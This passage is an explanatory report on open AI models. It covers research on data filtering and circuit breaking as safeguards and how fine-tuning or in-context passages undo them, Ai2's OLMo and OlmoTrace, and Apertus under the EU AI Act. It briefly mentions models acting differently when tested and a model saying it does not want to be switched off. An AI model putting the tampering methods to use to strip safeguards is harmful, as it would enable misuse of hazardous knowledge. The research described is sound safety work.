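Pythia showed that researchers could change a model's training data and measure the effect. EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then used the same approach to study a safeguard. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained on no text about a dangerous subject still lacks knowledge of it after someone tampers with the weights.

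Studying knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon would be hazardous, so the researchers used a stand-in called WMDP-Bio. It is a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but fairly harmless topics, such as virology and laboratory techniques, and comes with 24,453 scientific documents on the same subjects.

The filter has two stages:

- A language model drew up a list of technical terms from those documents. A simple program then searched the training data and let through every document with fewer than two of the terms, which was about 91% of them.
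- A small classifier, trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the flagged documents and judged whether they were really about the hazardous topics.

The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as training a model. It was meant to keep harmless biology documents that the first stage had flagged, so a developer who wants a stricter filter can skip it and remove everything flagged. O'Brien and colleagues tried both approaches. For the main part of training, they removed all flagged documents, 8.4% of the total, from the data for both filtered models. In a shorter final phase on higher-quality text, they again removed everything flagged (9.4%) for the strict version, but used the classifier for the milder one and removed 5%.

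All the models had the same design as the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. The researchers trained them from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using a model trained on unfiltered data as the baseline. For comparison, they also applied two existing safeguards to finished models. The first, circuit breaking, is extra training that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous material. The second combines circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which trains the model to resist disturbances to those signals.

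Measuring what a model knows was difficult because always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare the options.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version. They scored well below the baseline on multiple choice, though circuit breaking lowered scores somewhat further. Filtering did not noticeably reduce performance on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

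The bigger difference appeared when the researchers modified the models:

| What the researchers did | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking on an unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model on unrelated text | Ignorance persisted | Safeguard soon failed |
| Fine-tuned it on text about the hazardous topics | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
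| Put a relevant passage in the prompt | Model used the passage to answer | Model mostly failed to answer |
| Combined the last two | Failed | Failed |

The 10,000 steps used about 300 million tokens of text, and O'Brien and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested a safeguard on a comparable model against so much fine-tuning. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents can unintentionally destroy a safeguard such as circuit breaking, but fine-tuning a filtered model on documents unrelated to virology will not teach it the subject.

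This experiment needed openness about data more than about weights. To learn what a filter does, a researcher has to train two models on data that differ only in what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders could not learn from those efforts, but EleutherAI published its models and code, so others can examine how a model that never learned a subject differs internally from one trained to hide it.

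### What filtering does not prevent

Filtering failed when the hazardous information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could see the summary. This is a realistic situation because many AI systems can now search the web.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with access to such documents could read them without the model, which limits how much the model helps. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might help a reader understand a difficult paper or combine several. Casper and colleagues expect models, like people, to search for information better in fields they know well, so a model with no training in a subject may also be worse at finding and using papers about it. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

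Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model gave some protection against passages in the prompt, but no combination protected against fine-tuning and a passage together. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology by having a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors and adding the results to the training data. This brought no clear improvement over filtering and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because biology-like text helped them guess.

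Ten thousand steps is also not much in absolute terms. One fine-tuning run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. Suitable text may be harder to get than computing power. Making the WMDP documents and questions cost more than $200,000, and O'Brien and colleagues think material on real weapons would be harder to assemble. But they acknowledge that the amount and quality of text an attacker would need are not well understood.

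Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built safety into training partly by filtering out harmful and toxic text. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, filtering did not make them consistently more resistant to fine-tuning. They suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. A model can learn a specific laboratory fact only from the few documents that contain it, but rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on any particular fact and can emerge from almost any text.

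Casper and colleagues, whose survey describes 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models, see a similar pattern. Filtering has worked for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics, and one attempt on OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be least useful for hacking, because defending a computer system takes largely the same knowledge as attacking it.

### Research on tamper resistance in 2026

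Several researchers have since tried to make filtering more precise or harder to undo. Most have used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, trying to remove a model's medical knowledge while keeping its knowledge of biology.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had removed whole documents. A model can learn from fragments, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. Removing every document that contains such a fragment also discards a lot of harmless text.

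They trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering had a larger effect on larger models. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about one seven-thousandth of the training computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, and about one-thirtieth to match document filtering. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

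Rathi and Radford's filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered ones did. This addresses the concern that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous subject might not recognise a question about it, and so fail to refuse.

Casper and colleagues had suggested that methods for resisting tampering might work better if developers applied them during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this. They removed the most medical fifth of their training data, then used some of the removed documents in reverse. After every 50 ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Afterwards they counted how many tokens of medical articles it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one:

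| Safeguard | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

In the larger model, suppression multiplied the amount of fine-tuning needed by about 20, with little loss of general ability. However, it made the model somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject the researchers wanted to keep.

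These totals are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions about hazardous topics. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well it predicted the text of medical articles, and part of the recovery they saw was probably the model adapting to how such articles are written. On medical questions, the suppressed model remained worse than the document-filtered one throughout fine-tuning, although it ended level with the token-filtered one. Suppression increases the training needed to tamper with a model, but the amount is still far less than training a new model would take, since two million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the larger model was trained on.

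The studies report different effects of model size. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as models grew. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which covers protein models with up to 3 billion parameters, reports that recovery took more resources in larger models.

### Do findings on small models carry over?

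The largest models in these language experiments have 12 billion parameters, and those in the filtering studies have at most 6.9 billion. Leading models are far larger, and they can reason at length and work as agents. EleutherAI argued for releasing large models because important abilities appear only at scale, and the same argument now counts against relying on small ones.

For example, a researcher who had only the Pythia models below 2.8 billion parameters would probably have concluded that a model's answers depend little on how often the training text mentions something. Similarly, anyone who tested suppression only at 113 million parameters would have seen a threefold gain and missed the twentyfold one.

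The models in *Deep Ignorance* were deliberately weak. The researchers stopped training once the baseline answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, and they did not train the models to hold conversations. Casper and colleagues leave open whether a much stronger model could work out the missing knowledge from general chemistry and biology, or learn it from the few documents that a filter misses.

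Researchers usually address this by measuring a trend across several model sizes and checking whether it holds. Pythia makes this possible, and a trend is better evidence than a result at one size. Rathi and Radford's trend is encouraging because it covers a wide range of sizes, but it would still have to continue well beyond 1.8 billion parameters. Although Rathi works at Anthropic, the study used small models and a medical substitute for dangerous abilities, because training models large enough to show the real ones was too expensive.

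Large open-weight models fill part of the gap. DeepSeek R1, for example, has let independent researchers study a model close to the leading ones. They can look in R1 for an effect first seen in a small model, but they cannot retrain R1 to confirm the cause because they don't have its training data.

Findings about causes seem more likely to carry over to larger models than exact quantities. It is reasonable to expect that a large model will also be harder to teach a subject missing from its training data than one it was merely trained not to reveal. But a small filtered model withstanding 10,000 training steps is not a good reason to expect a large one to do the same.

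### Could structured access serve instead?

Developers have long had alternatives to publishing everything at once. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane used 42 interviews with AI researchers to study two of them, OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 and the platform that let outsiders use GPT-3 without having its weights. EleutherAI's founders started their project because they thought access through that platform was not enough.

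*EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman's statement to a US Senate forum, gives examples of how companies use their control over access. She reported that they regularly suspend the accounts of researchers who test their models' limits. She also described academics who helped Google build Baldur, a system for formal reasoning based on an unpublished model, and lost access to it when the project ended.

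Better terms could address these objections to how companies have granted access. A developer could promise researchers white-box access on its own computers for a fixed period and let an independent body choose the researchers. For questions about the most capable models, such as whether they behave differently when they detect a test, such access would be more useful than any number of small open models.

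Experiments like those with Pythia would be harder to arrange with a company's closed model. Researchers would need the training data in its original order, the checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. A company could provide all this, but it has commercial and legal reasons to keep its data secret. Biderman said that every month she spoke to another organisation that wanted to be more open but held back because copyright law on AI training was unclear.

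The research described here strongly supports publishing small models together with their data, because they add very little risk and much of the work would have been impossible without them. It supports publishing the weights of the most capable models much less strongly. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, trained their own models on public text and did not need anyone else's weights. Outside teams do need a large model's weights to test whether its safeguards survive tampering, but a developer could give them access before release, when the results can still change the decision to release.

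EleutherAI decides separately whether to publish each part of its work. It released the *Deep Ignorance* models and the filter code, but withheld the dataset of filtered material as a precaution.

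## OLMo: publicly funded models with open training data

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started the institute in 2014, and it long relied on his fortune. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia agreed to support Ai2's open models with $152 million. Like EleutherAI's Pythia, OLMo is fully open, but Ai2 also wants it to compete with the open-weight models that companies release.

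### What Ai2 publishes at each stage

Ai2 released the first OLMo in early 2024. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, which had up to 32 billion parameters and came with thousands of intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 released the current generation, Olmo 3, in November 2025, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *Olmo 3*, use the term "model flow" for everything that goes into a model, from the first data to the finished weights. Ai2 publishes its code and training logs, checkpoints from every stage, and the data:

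| Stage | What the model trains on | Data that Ai2 publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code, mathematics and encyclopaedic text | The training mix, the 9-trillion-token pool behind it and a small sample |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens of harder material, including worked reasoning | The mix, a 2-trillion-token pool and a small sample |
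| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, including very long documents | The mix and a 640-billion-token pool |
| Post-training | Example answers, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice problems | A separate dataset for each step |

A pool is the cleaned text from which Ai2 selected its training mix. Researchers can use the pool to see what Ai2 left out as well as what it used, and to train a model on a different selection.

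Ai2 turns the base model into three kinds of finished model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without first training on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions.

Ai2 publishes all of Olmo 3's datasets and puts no licence restrictions on them, whereas BigScience could publish fewer than half of BLOOM's 498 datasets. Ai2 says in its announcement of Olmo 3 that it does not collect text from sites that explicitly disallow it, including paywalled ones. This protects authors less than asking permission, as BigScience did with some data owners. Site owners who let a program read their pages have not necessarily agreed to let others redistribute them, and Ai2 can waive only its own rights in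 the data.

Publishing this much takes a lot of storage. In August 2026 Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's space on its site to nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) and lifted the usual limits on download speed, according to Ai2 (2026).

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors. That is about 1.4 million processor-hours, which would cost $2.75 million at a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. BigScience's final training run for BLOOM took only a fifth fewer processor-hours, though on slower chips.

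That price leaves out the research that came before the final run. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. If the same were true of Olmo 3, the computing would have cost about $15 million in total. Ai2 uses the estimate to argue for openness, since companies keep most of their exploratory results private and other laboratories have to pay to repeat the experiments. The figure comes from Ai2's internal research, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

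### How NSF and Nvidia came to fund it

NSF and Nvidia support the Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI) project. Multimodal models handle images and video as well as text. NSF said it made the award because AI research had become too expensive for university laboratories, which limited the questions their researchers could study. NSF made the award through a programme for research infrastructure that is too large for an ordinary grant but too small to be a national facility.

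The award also served a political aim. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the United States to produce the leading open models, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the partnership put that plan into practice. Nvidia has a commercial interest as well, because researchers who build on OMAI will probably do much of that work on Nvidia's chips.

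NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to the project over five years from August 2025. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the total as a combination of funding and infrastructure. Noah A. Smith of Ai2 and the University of Washington leads the project. According to Ai2 (2025), the project also supports teams at the University of Washington, the University of Hawaiʻi at Hilo, the University of New Hampshire and the University of New Mexico. Their shares seem small, at least in Hawaiʻi, where UH Hilo (2025) reported receiving just over $1.4 million.

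In return, Ai2 is to build models trained on scientific data and literature, with early uses in finding new materials and predicting what proteins do. NSF's announcement calls for a "fully open suite" of models. Ai2 uses "fully open" for models that it shares with their data, code, evaluations and documentation, so that others can analyse, modify or retrain them from scratch. Peddie also reports in *Allen Institute to lead $152 million NSF open AI model program* that Ai2 will release complete weights and training data.

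Ai2 announced on May 7, 2026 that the project's computing system was running. The system uses Nvidia's B300 processors. Cirrascale, a cloud computing company, manages it at a site that GeekWire reports is outside Austin, Texas. Ai2 did not say in its announcement how many processors the system has.

The five-year award of $152 million averages about $30 million a year, which is more than ten times EleutherAI's reported budget and would pay for many training runs the size of Olmo 3's. The full award would not pay for one leading model.

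### How Olmo 3 compares with open-weight models

After the first release, Ai2 continued the Think model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors. It published the result as Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with Ai2's previous model and with open-weight models of about the same size, including Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Google's Gemma 3:

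| Test (score out of 100) | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B | OLMo 2 Instruct 32B | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 VL 32B Thinking | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 0.9 | 70.9 | 78.8 | 22.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 10.6 | 90.2 | 84.8 | 39.0 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 68.1 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 55.1 | 31.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.4 | 77.1 | 88.8 | 90.1 | 74.6 |
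| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 57.5 | 36.4 | 67.3 | 67.4 | 45.0 |

In mathematics, Olmo 3.1 scored well above Gemma 3 and close to the Qwen models. It scored about ten points below the Qwen models on advanced science questions, which matters for a project meant to serve scientists. One likely reason is that Ai2 trained Olmo 3 on about a sixth as much text as Alibaba used for Qwen 3, and a model can learn a fact only if its training text contains or implies it. Ai2 ran these tests itself, but anyone can download its evaluation code and repeat them.

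Ai2 had not announced an Olmo 4 by the end of November 2026. Its main language model releases in the meantime were smaller or experimental. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from March 2026, combines two network designs and in some cases matches earlier models with about half as much training data.

On November 30, 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models meant to update Pythia's approach. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, Pythia's largest model does no better than guessing on MMLU, so researchers cannot use it to study how models develop the abilities MMLU tests. The Olmicro models range from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single machine with eight processors, so many university groups could repeat the training.

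Ai2 also used Olmicro to test whether results from small models predict those of a larger one. A trend line fitted to the average test scores of the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for research on small models, but the largest Olmicro model is only about twice the size of the next largest. An average over many tests is also easier to predict than the point at which a particular ability appears.

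### OlmoTrace: finding the text behind an answer

OlmoTrace is a tool that finds documents in the training data that match an OLMo model's output. Ai2 added it to its public chat site in April 2025 and says it searches trillions of tokens in real time (Ai2, 2025). A search that fast needs an index of the whole dataset, which only someone with a copy of the data can make. Nobody outside Alibaba could build the same tool for Qwen 3, because the company has published the model's weights but not its pretraining data.

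Suppose Olmo 3 answers a user's question by giving a bridge's opening year as 1931, when it opened in 1937. The user runs OlmoTrace on the answer to find matching training text. If a web page contains the same sentence with the wrong year, the model probably learned the mistake from that page or copies of it, and Ai2 could correct the data. If the matching pages all give 1937, the model had the right information in training and still got the answer wrong. If no page mentions the bridge, the model was probably guessing, in which case it needs training to express uncertainty when it lacks information. A user with only the model's weights couldn't distinguish these three cases.

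Open training data could also help safety researchers investigate worrying answers. When a model writes that it does not want anyone to switch it off, it may be repeating a line from a science-fiction story, or it may have generated a new sentence. Finding the line in a story in the training data would give researchers a specific explanation to test, though it would not prove that the model is harmless.

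OlmoTrace finds training text that matches a model's answer, but a match does not show that the document caused the answer. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, none of which had much effect on the answer, and a model can learn an idea from a page without reusing its words. Ai2 therefore claimed too much when it announced Olmo 3 and said that OlmoTrace lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". To show that a document caused an answer, a researcher would have to change the data and retrain, as Biderman and colleagues did with the pronouns in Pythia's training text. Researchers can use OlmoTrace to help choose which documents to change, and they can retrain from Ai2's checkpoints instead of starting from the beginning.

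Some of Olmo 3's post-training data is synthetic, meaning a model wrote it. If that model is closed or open-weight, OlmoTrace can find the synthetic example but not the text the other model learned from.

Outside researchers at Georgia Tech traced an ability, rather than a single answer, back to OLMo's training data. They found that writing with a lot of dialogue and personal interaction had an outsized influence on the ability to reason about social situations, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

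### Separating learning from memorisation

Open data also lets researchers check whether a model has really improved, because they can search the training data for test questions or close copies of them. This overlap, called contamination, can let a model score well from memory.

Contamination has caused particular confusion in research on reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues note that most of this research starts from open-weight models whose earlier training data is secret. Some experiments found that false rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is right, improved a model's scores as much as real ones. Such rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, but if the model had already seen the test during midtraining, almost any further training might lead it to produce the memorised answers. Researchers who cannot search the midtraining data have no direct way to check this.

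Olmo 3's RL-Zero models are meant to help researchers tell whether memorisation explains a model's gains from reinforcement learning. Ai2 removed from the reinforcement-learning data anything that overlapped with the pretraining and midtraining data, and published all three datasets. If an RL-Zero model improves, other researchers can search every document it trained on for evidence of memorisation.

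In *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText*, Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues (2026) at Google retrained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on Google's own chips to show that their training software worked properly. They started from Ai2's untrained weights, used its published data and settings, and compared their model's errors in predicting text with those in Ai2's logs.

At one point the Google model seemed to be outperforming the original, but when the engineers tested it on text held out of training, they found that the advantage came from memorisation. A bug in the program that supplied the training text had caused this, presumably by repeating some passages. After they fixed the bug, the Google model's results closely followed Ai2's over the full 5.9 trillion tokens.

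The experiment is good evidence that Ai2's published recipe is complete enough for others to use. The experiment was not fully independent, because Ai2 staff took part and the main run began from Ai2's starting weights. A shorter run from different starting weights also followed Ai2's results closely, but covered only 3.5% of the training. The Google team had not yet repeated the long-context stage or the post-training.

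### Reliance on Nvidia and a few funders

Nvidia provides slightly more than half of OMAI's money and makes the processors in its computing system. If Nvidia did not support a second project, Ai2 would need a new funder and a new source of computing power. Google's work shows that the recipe does not depend on Nvidia's chips, so other organisations could continue using OLMo's methods on different hardware, though they would still have to pay for it.

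The award made Ai2 less dependent on Paul Allen's estate, but Ai2's main funder is still a foundation that Allen planned, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology. GeekWire reported in May 2026 that the fund now considers individual proposals instead of giving Ai2 an overall annual budget. People who knew the situation said the change had contributed to staff leaving. A spokesperson for the fund had said earlier that Ai2's "work and mission remain the same".

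Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive, left in March 2026 and joined Microsoft. At least nine others from the institute also left for Microsoft, including core members of the OLMo team. Ettinger and colleagues list 30 core contributors to Olmo 3, of whom at least seven have left Ai2, six for Microsoft. Hanna Hajishirzi, one of OMAI's leaders, also went to Microsoft but would keep a post at the University of Washington, according to GeekWire. Smith stayed to lead the project.

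Bill Hilf, who chairs Ai2's board, gave cost as a reason for Farhadi's departure. Farhadi wanted to work on AI at the largest scale, and Hilf told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". The board had to consider whether trying to keep up with companies that spend billions was the best use of charitable money. Hilf added that Ai2's plans for 2026 were fully funded and that the change would not affect OMAI.

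Ai2 later described the losses as "a small number of departures" and pointed to the new computing system as evidence of progress. Those who left included people who knew how to build the models. Open documentation lets new employees read their code, logs and failed experiments, but it doesn't replace the judgement needed to plan the next model. In August 2026, Ai2 still had an interim chief executive, Peter Clark.

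### How far OLMo is from the leading models

In an interview published by Ai2 (2026), Clark says OLMo and Ai2's other projects prove "you can be open and still operate at the frontier". Nathan Lambert, who worked on OLMo's post-training until leaving in 2026, disagrees. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert calls the models "far from the frontier in performance", even compared with others of their size. Lambert also thinks fully open post-training methods are about as far behind as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing.

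Lambert's view seems closer to the truth in late 2026. Olmo 3.1 was near the best open-weight models of its size when Ai2 released it, but it is now a year old and Ai2 has not replaced it. Lambert still regards the work as valuable because public recipes let graduate students ask precise questions about training that Ai2 would never have time to answer. A model doesn't have to be the best for that purpose, but it has to resemble current models closely enough for the answers to apply to them.

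Ai2 is preparing to build larger models. In October 2026 it released Olmo-core 3, a system for training mixture-of-experts models, which need less computation to run because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, describes the system as one of the main ones behind the next generation of Olmo and says its design allows for models in the trillion-parameter range. A trillion-parameter model would be about 30 times the size of the larger version of Olmo 3, but Ai2 has not promised to train one.

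### Safety testing before release

Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 gives one overall safety score for each finished model. The 32-billion-parameter Think model scored 68.8, about the same as Qwen 3 32B (69.0) but well below Qwen 3 VL (82.7). The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 87.3, the highest of the five models in its comparison.

These scores are for the models as Ai2 released them, so they are most useful to people who want to build an ordinary product. They are little help in judging the risk of deliberate misuse by people who fine-tune the refusals away. To estimate that risk before release, a developer would have to remove the refusals itself and measure what the model could then help someone do.

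Olmo 3 probably adds little risk. Qwen 3 was already available to download and had more scientific knowledge, so a person looking for help with a weapon would have had little reason to choose Olmo. The training data came largely from web pages and papers that people could already read. Publishing the data also helps research on safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues tested data filtering on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Other researchers could now filter Ai2's data and repeat the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, if they could raise a few million dollars for computing.

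This argument depends on OLMo remaining less capable than other downloadable models, and OMAI's purpose is to improve OLMo. NSF and Ai2 committed to full openness in August 2025, before anyone had built or tested the models the award would fund. Their announcements of the award mention no safety test required before release and no exception for dangerous data. EleutherAI, which had made no such commitment to a funder, was free to withhold its dataset of hazardous biology. Ai2's *NSF OMAI* page lists scientific and technical advisory boards that could review decisions about what to release, but it doesn't describe that as their role.

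## Apertus: a national model built to comply with European law

In September 2025, three Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a family of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The institutions are ETH Zurich and EPFL, both federal technical universities, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. Apertus is fully open, like OLMo, and also depends largely on public money. Unlike Ai2, the Swiss institutions required their training data to satisfy Swiss law and the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence.

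### Who built Apertus and who pays for it

ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme with its own steering committee. Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich run its Apertus project. According to EPFL's *Apertus*, CSCS supplied more than 10 million processor-hours on the Alps supercomputer for the language model and related research. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, also provided funding, and Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecommunications company, contributed as a partner. Unlike BigScience, which also used a public supercomputer, Apertus has a legal entity, the Swiss National AI Institute, which acts as the model's provider under EU law.

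*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger model's main training run took about 6 million processor-hours, excluding failures and downtime. That is more than four times as many as Ai2 used for its 32-billion-parameter Think model, and would cost $12 million at $2 per processor-hour. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia processors in Alps. Repeating it with everything working would take about 90 days and 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which CSCS gets from hydropower.

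Other Swiss researchers want the same processors. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus user community, acknowledges some debate over how much of the public computing it receives, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

The team trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, about 40% of them in languages other than English. The text covers 1,811 languages, but most appear at roughly their natural frequency on the web, so many contribute very little. Post-training used 149 languages, and the tests covered 94. For Romansh, a Swiss national language with about 60,000 speakers, the team wrote or collected nearly 47,000 training examples. The larger model scored 44.7 when translating standard written Romansh into German, compared with 35.6 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The score measures overlap with human translations.

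OLMo's openness helped the Swiss team check its training method. The team trained its own design on the exact data that Ai2 had used at the start of OLMo 2's training, and reached the same error as OLMo 2 with 46% less text at 1 billion parameters and 30% less at 7 billion. Because the data was identical, the difference had to come from the design and training method.

Version 1.5 followed in July 2026. Starting from the original weights, the team trained the larger model on another 2 trillion tokens and the smaller one on another 4 trillion. The new version accepts images and audio as well as text, is better at following instructions and using software tools, and can reason at length before answering.

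### What the EU AI Act requires

Switzerland is outside the EU, but the Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations, about 67 times the threshold.

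Providers of these models have four main duties:

- keep technical documentation for regulators;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Open-source providers are exempt from both documentation duties, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training summary, because published weights reveal almost nothing about the data used to train them.

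To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions, a provider must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, license it so that people can use, change and share it, and not charge for it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* describes these conditions as stringent. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, or if it requires companies with many users to get a separate licence. Apertus uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such terms.

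The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that are specific to the most advanced models and could have a large effect across the EU. An open licence makes a model easier to inspect, but it doesn't reduce the harm the model could do. Providers of these models, open or closed, must notify the Commission, test the models (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

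The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can designate models below that level. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per parameter for each token. For the larger Apertus that gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴

which is close to the team's more detailed figure and about two thirds of the threshold. The extra training for version 1.5 would bring the total to roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴, if each token took as much computation as before. A model of this size would cross the line after about 22 trillion tokens. Computation is only a rough guide to danger, since Apertus comes fairly close to the threshold while performing far below the leading models.

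The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a month before the first Apertus release. The Commission gained the power to enforce them, including with fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Many providers were slow to publish training summaries. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) found no meaningful ones for new models from OpenAI, Google or the French company Mistral. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin published five days after enforcement began, gave most of the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. The Lab later counted 80 summaries and 46 models without one (*GPAI Training Transparency*). Its researchers had developed the grading method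 in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

The AI Accountability Lab called the summary of Apertus's training data a role model for the AI Act's transparency rules. The version for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), names the main datasets and their licences and links to a complete list. The institute has not signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which providers can use to show they comply with the Act, but it has published its own code.

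### Removing text whose owners object

EU copyright law lets developers copy lawfully accessible text for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, for example in a form that software can read. Website owners usually do this in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Developers who respect this file generally check it only when they collect the pages, so if a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles collected earlier stayed in the datasets.

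The Apertus team applied websites' objections to AI crawling retroactively, to text that had already been collected. It ranked websites by how much text they had contributed to two large web collections, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages. It then downloaded each site's robots.txt as of January 2025. If the file blocked any of a list of AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every collection back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the tokens in other languages.

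If a site had gone offline or had no robots.txt file, the team treated its text as usable. The method applies opt-outs to whole websites, so an author whose essay appears on someone else's site cannot opt out, and copies of a blocked article can remain in the data if they appear on other sites. For version 1.5, the institute reused the January 2025 list although the new data runs to April 2026. A site that began blocking AI crawlers in mid-2025 is not on the list, and the model may have been trained on pages collected before the block.

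Two more filters deal with the text's content. The first replaces email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. It searches for fixed patterns, so it misses personal information such as a sentence about a named person's illness. The team did not apply it to code and mathematics because it produced too many false alarms there. The second uses classifiers in nine languages to score documents for racism, sexism, violence and similar content, and removes the worst-scoring 5% in each language.

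For code, the team used BigCode's collection of permissively licensed programs. It also checked the licences of its post-training datasets and dropped any that forbade commercial use or required people to share derived works on the same terms.

### Making the model forget exact wording

Even lawfully collected text can cause trouble if a model repeats it word for word. The Apertus team used a training method called the Goldfish loss, which leaves gaps in what the model learns to predict. Normally a model is trained to predict every token from those before it. With the Goldfish loss, it still reads every token, but about one in 50 does not count towards its error:

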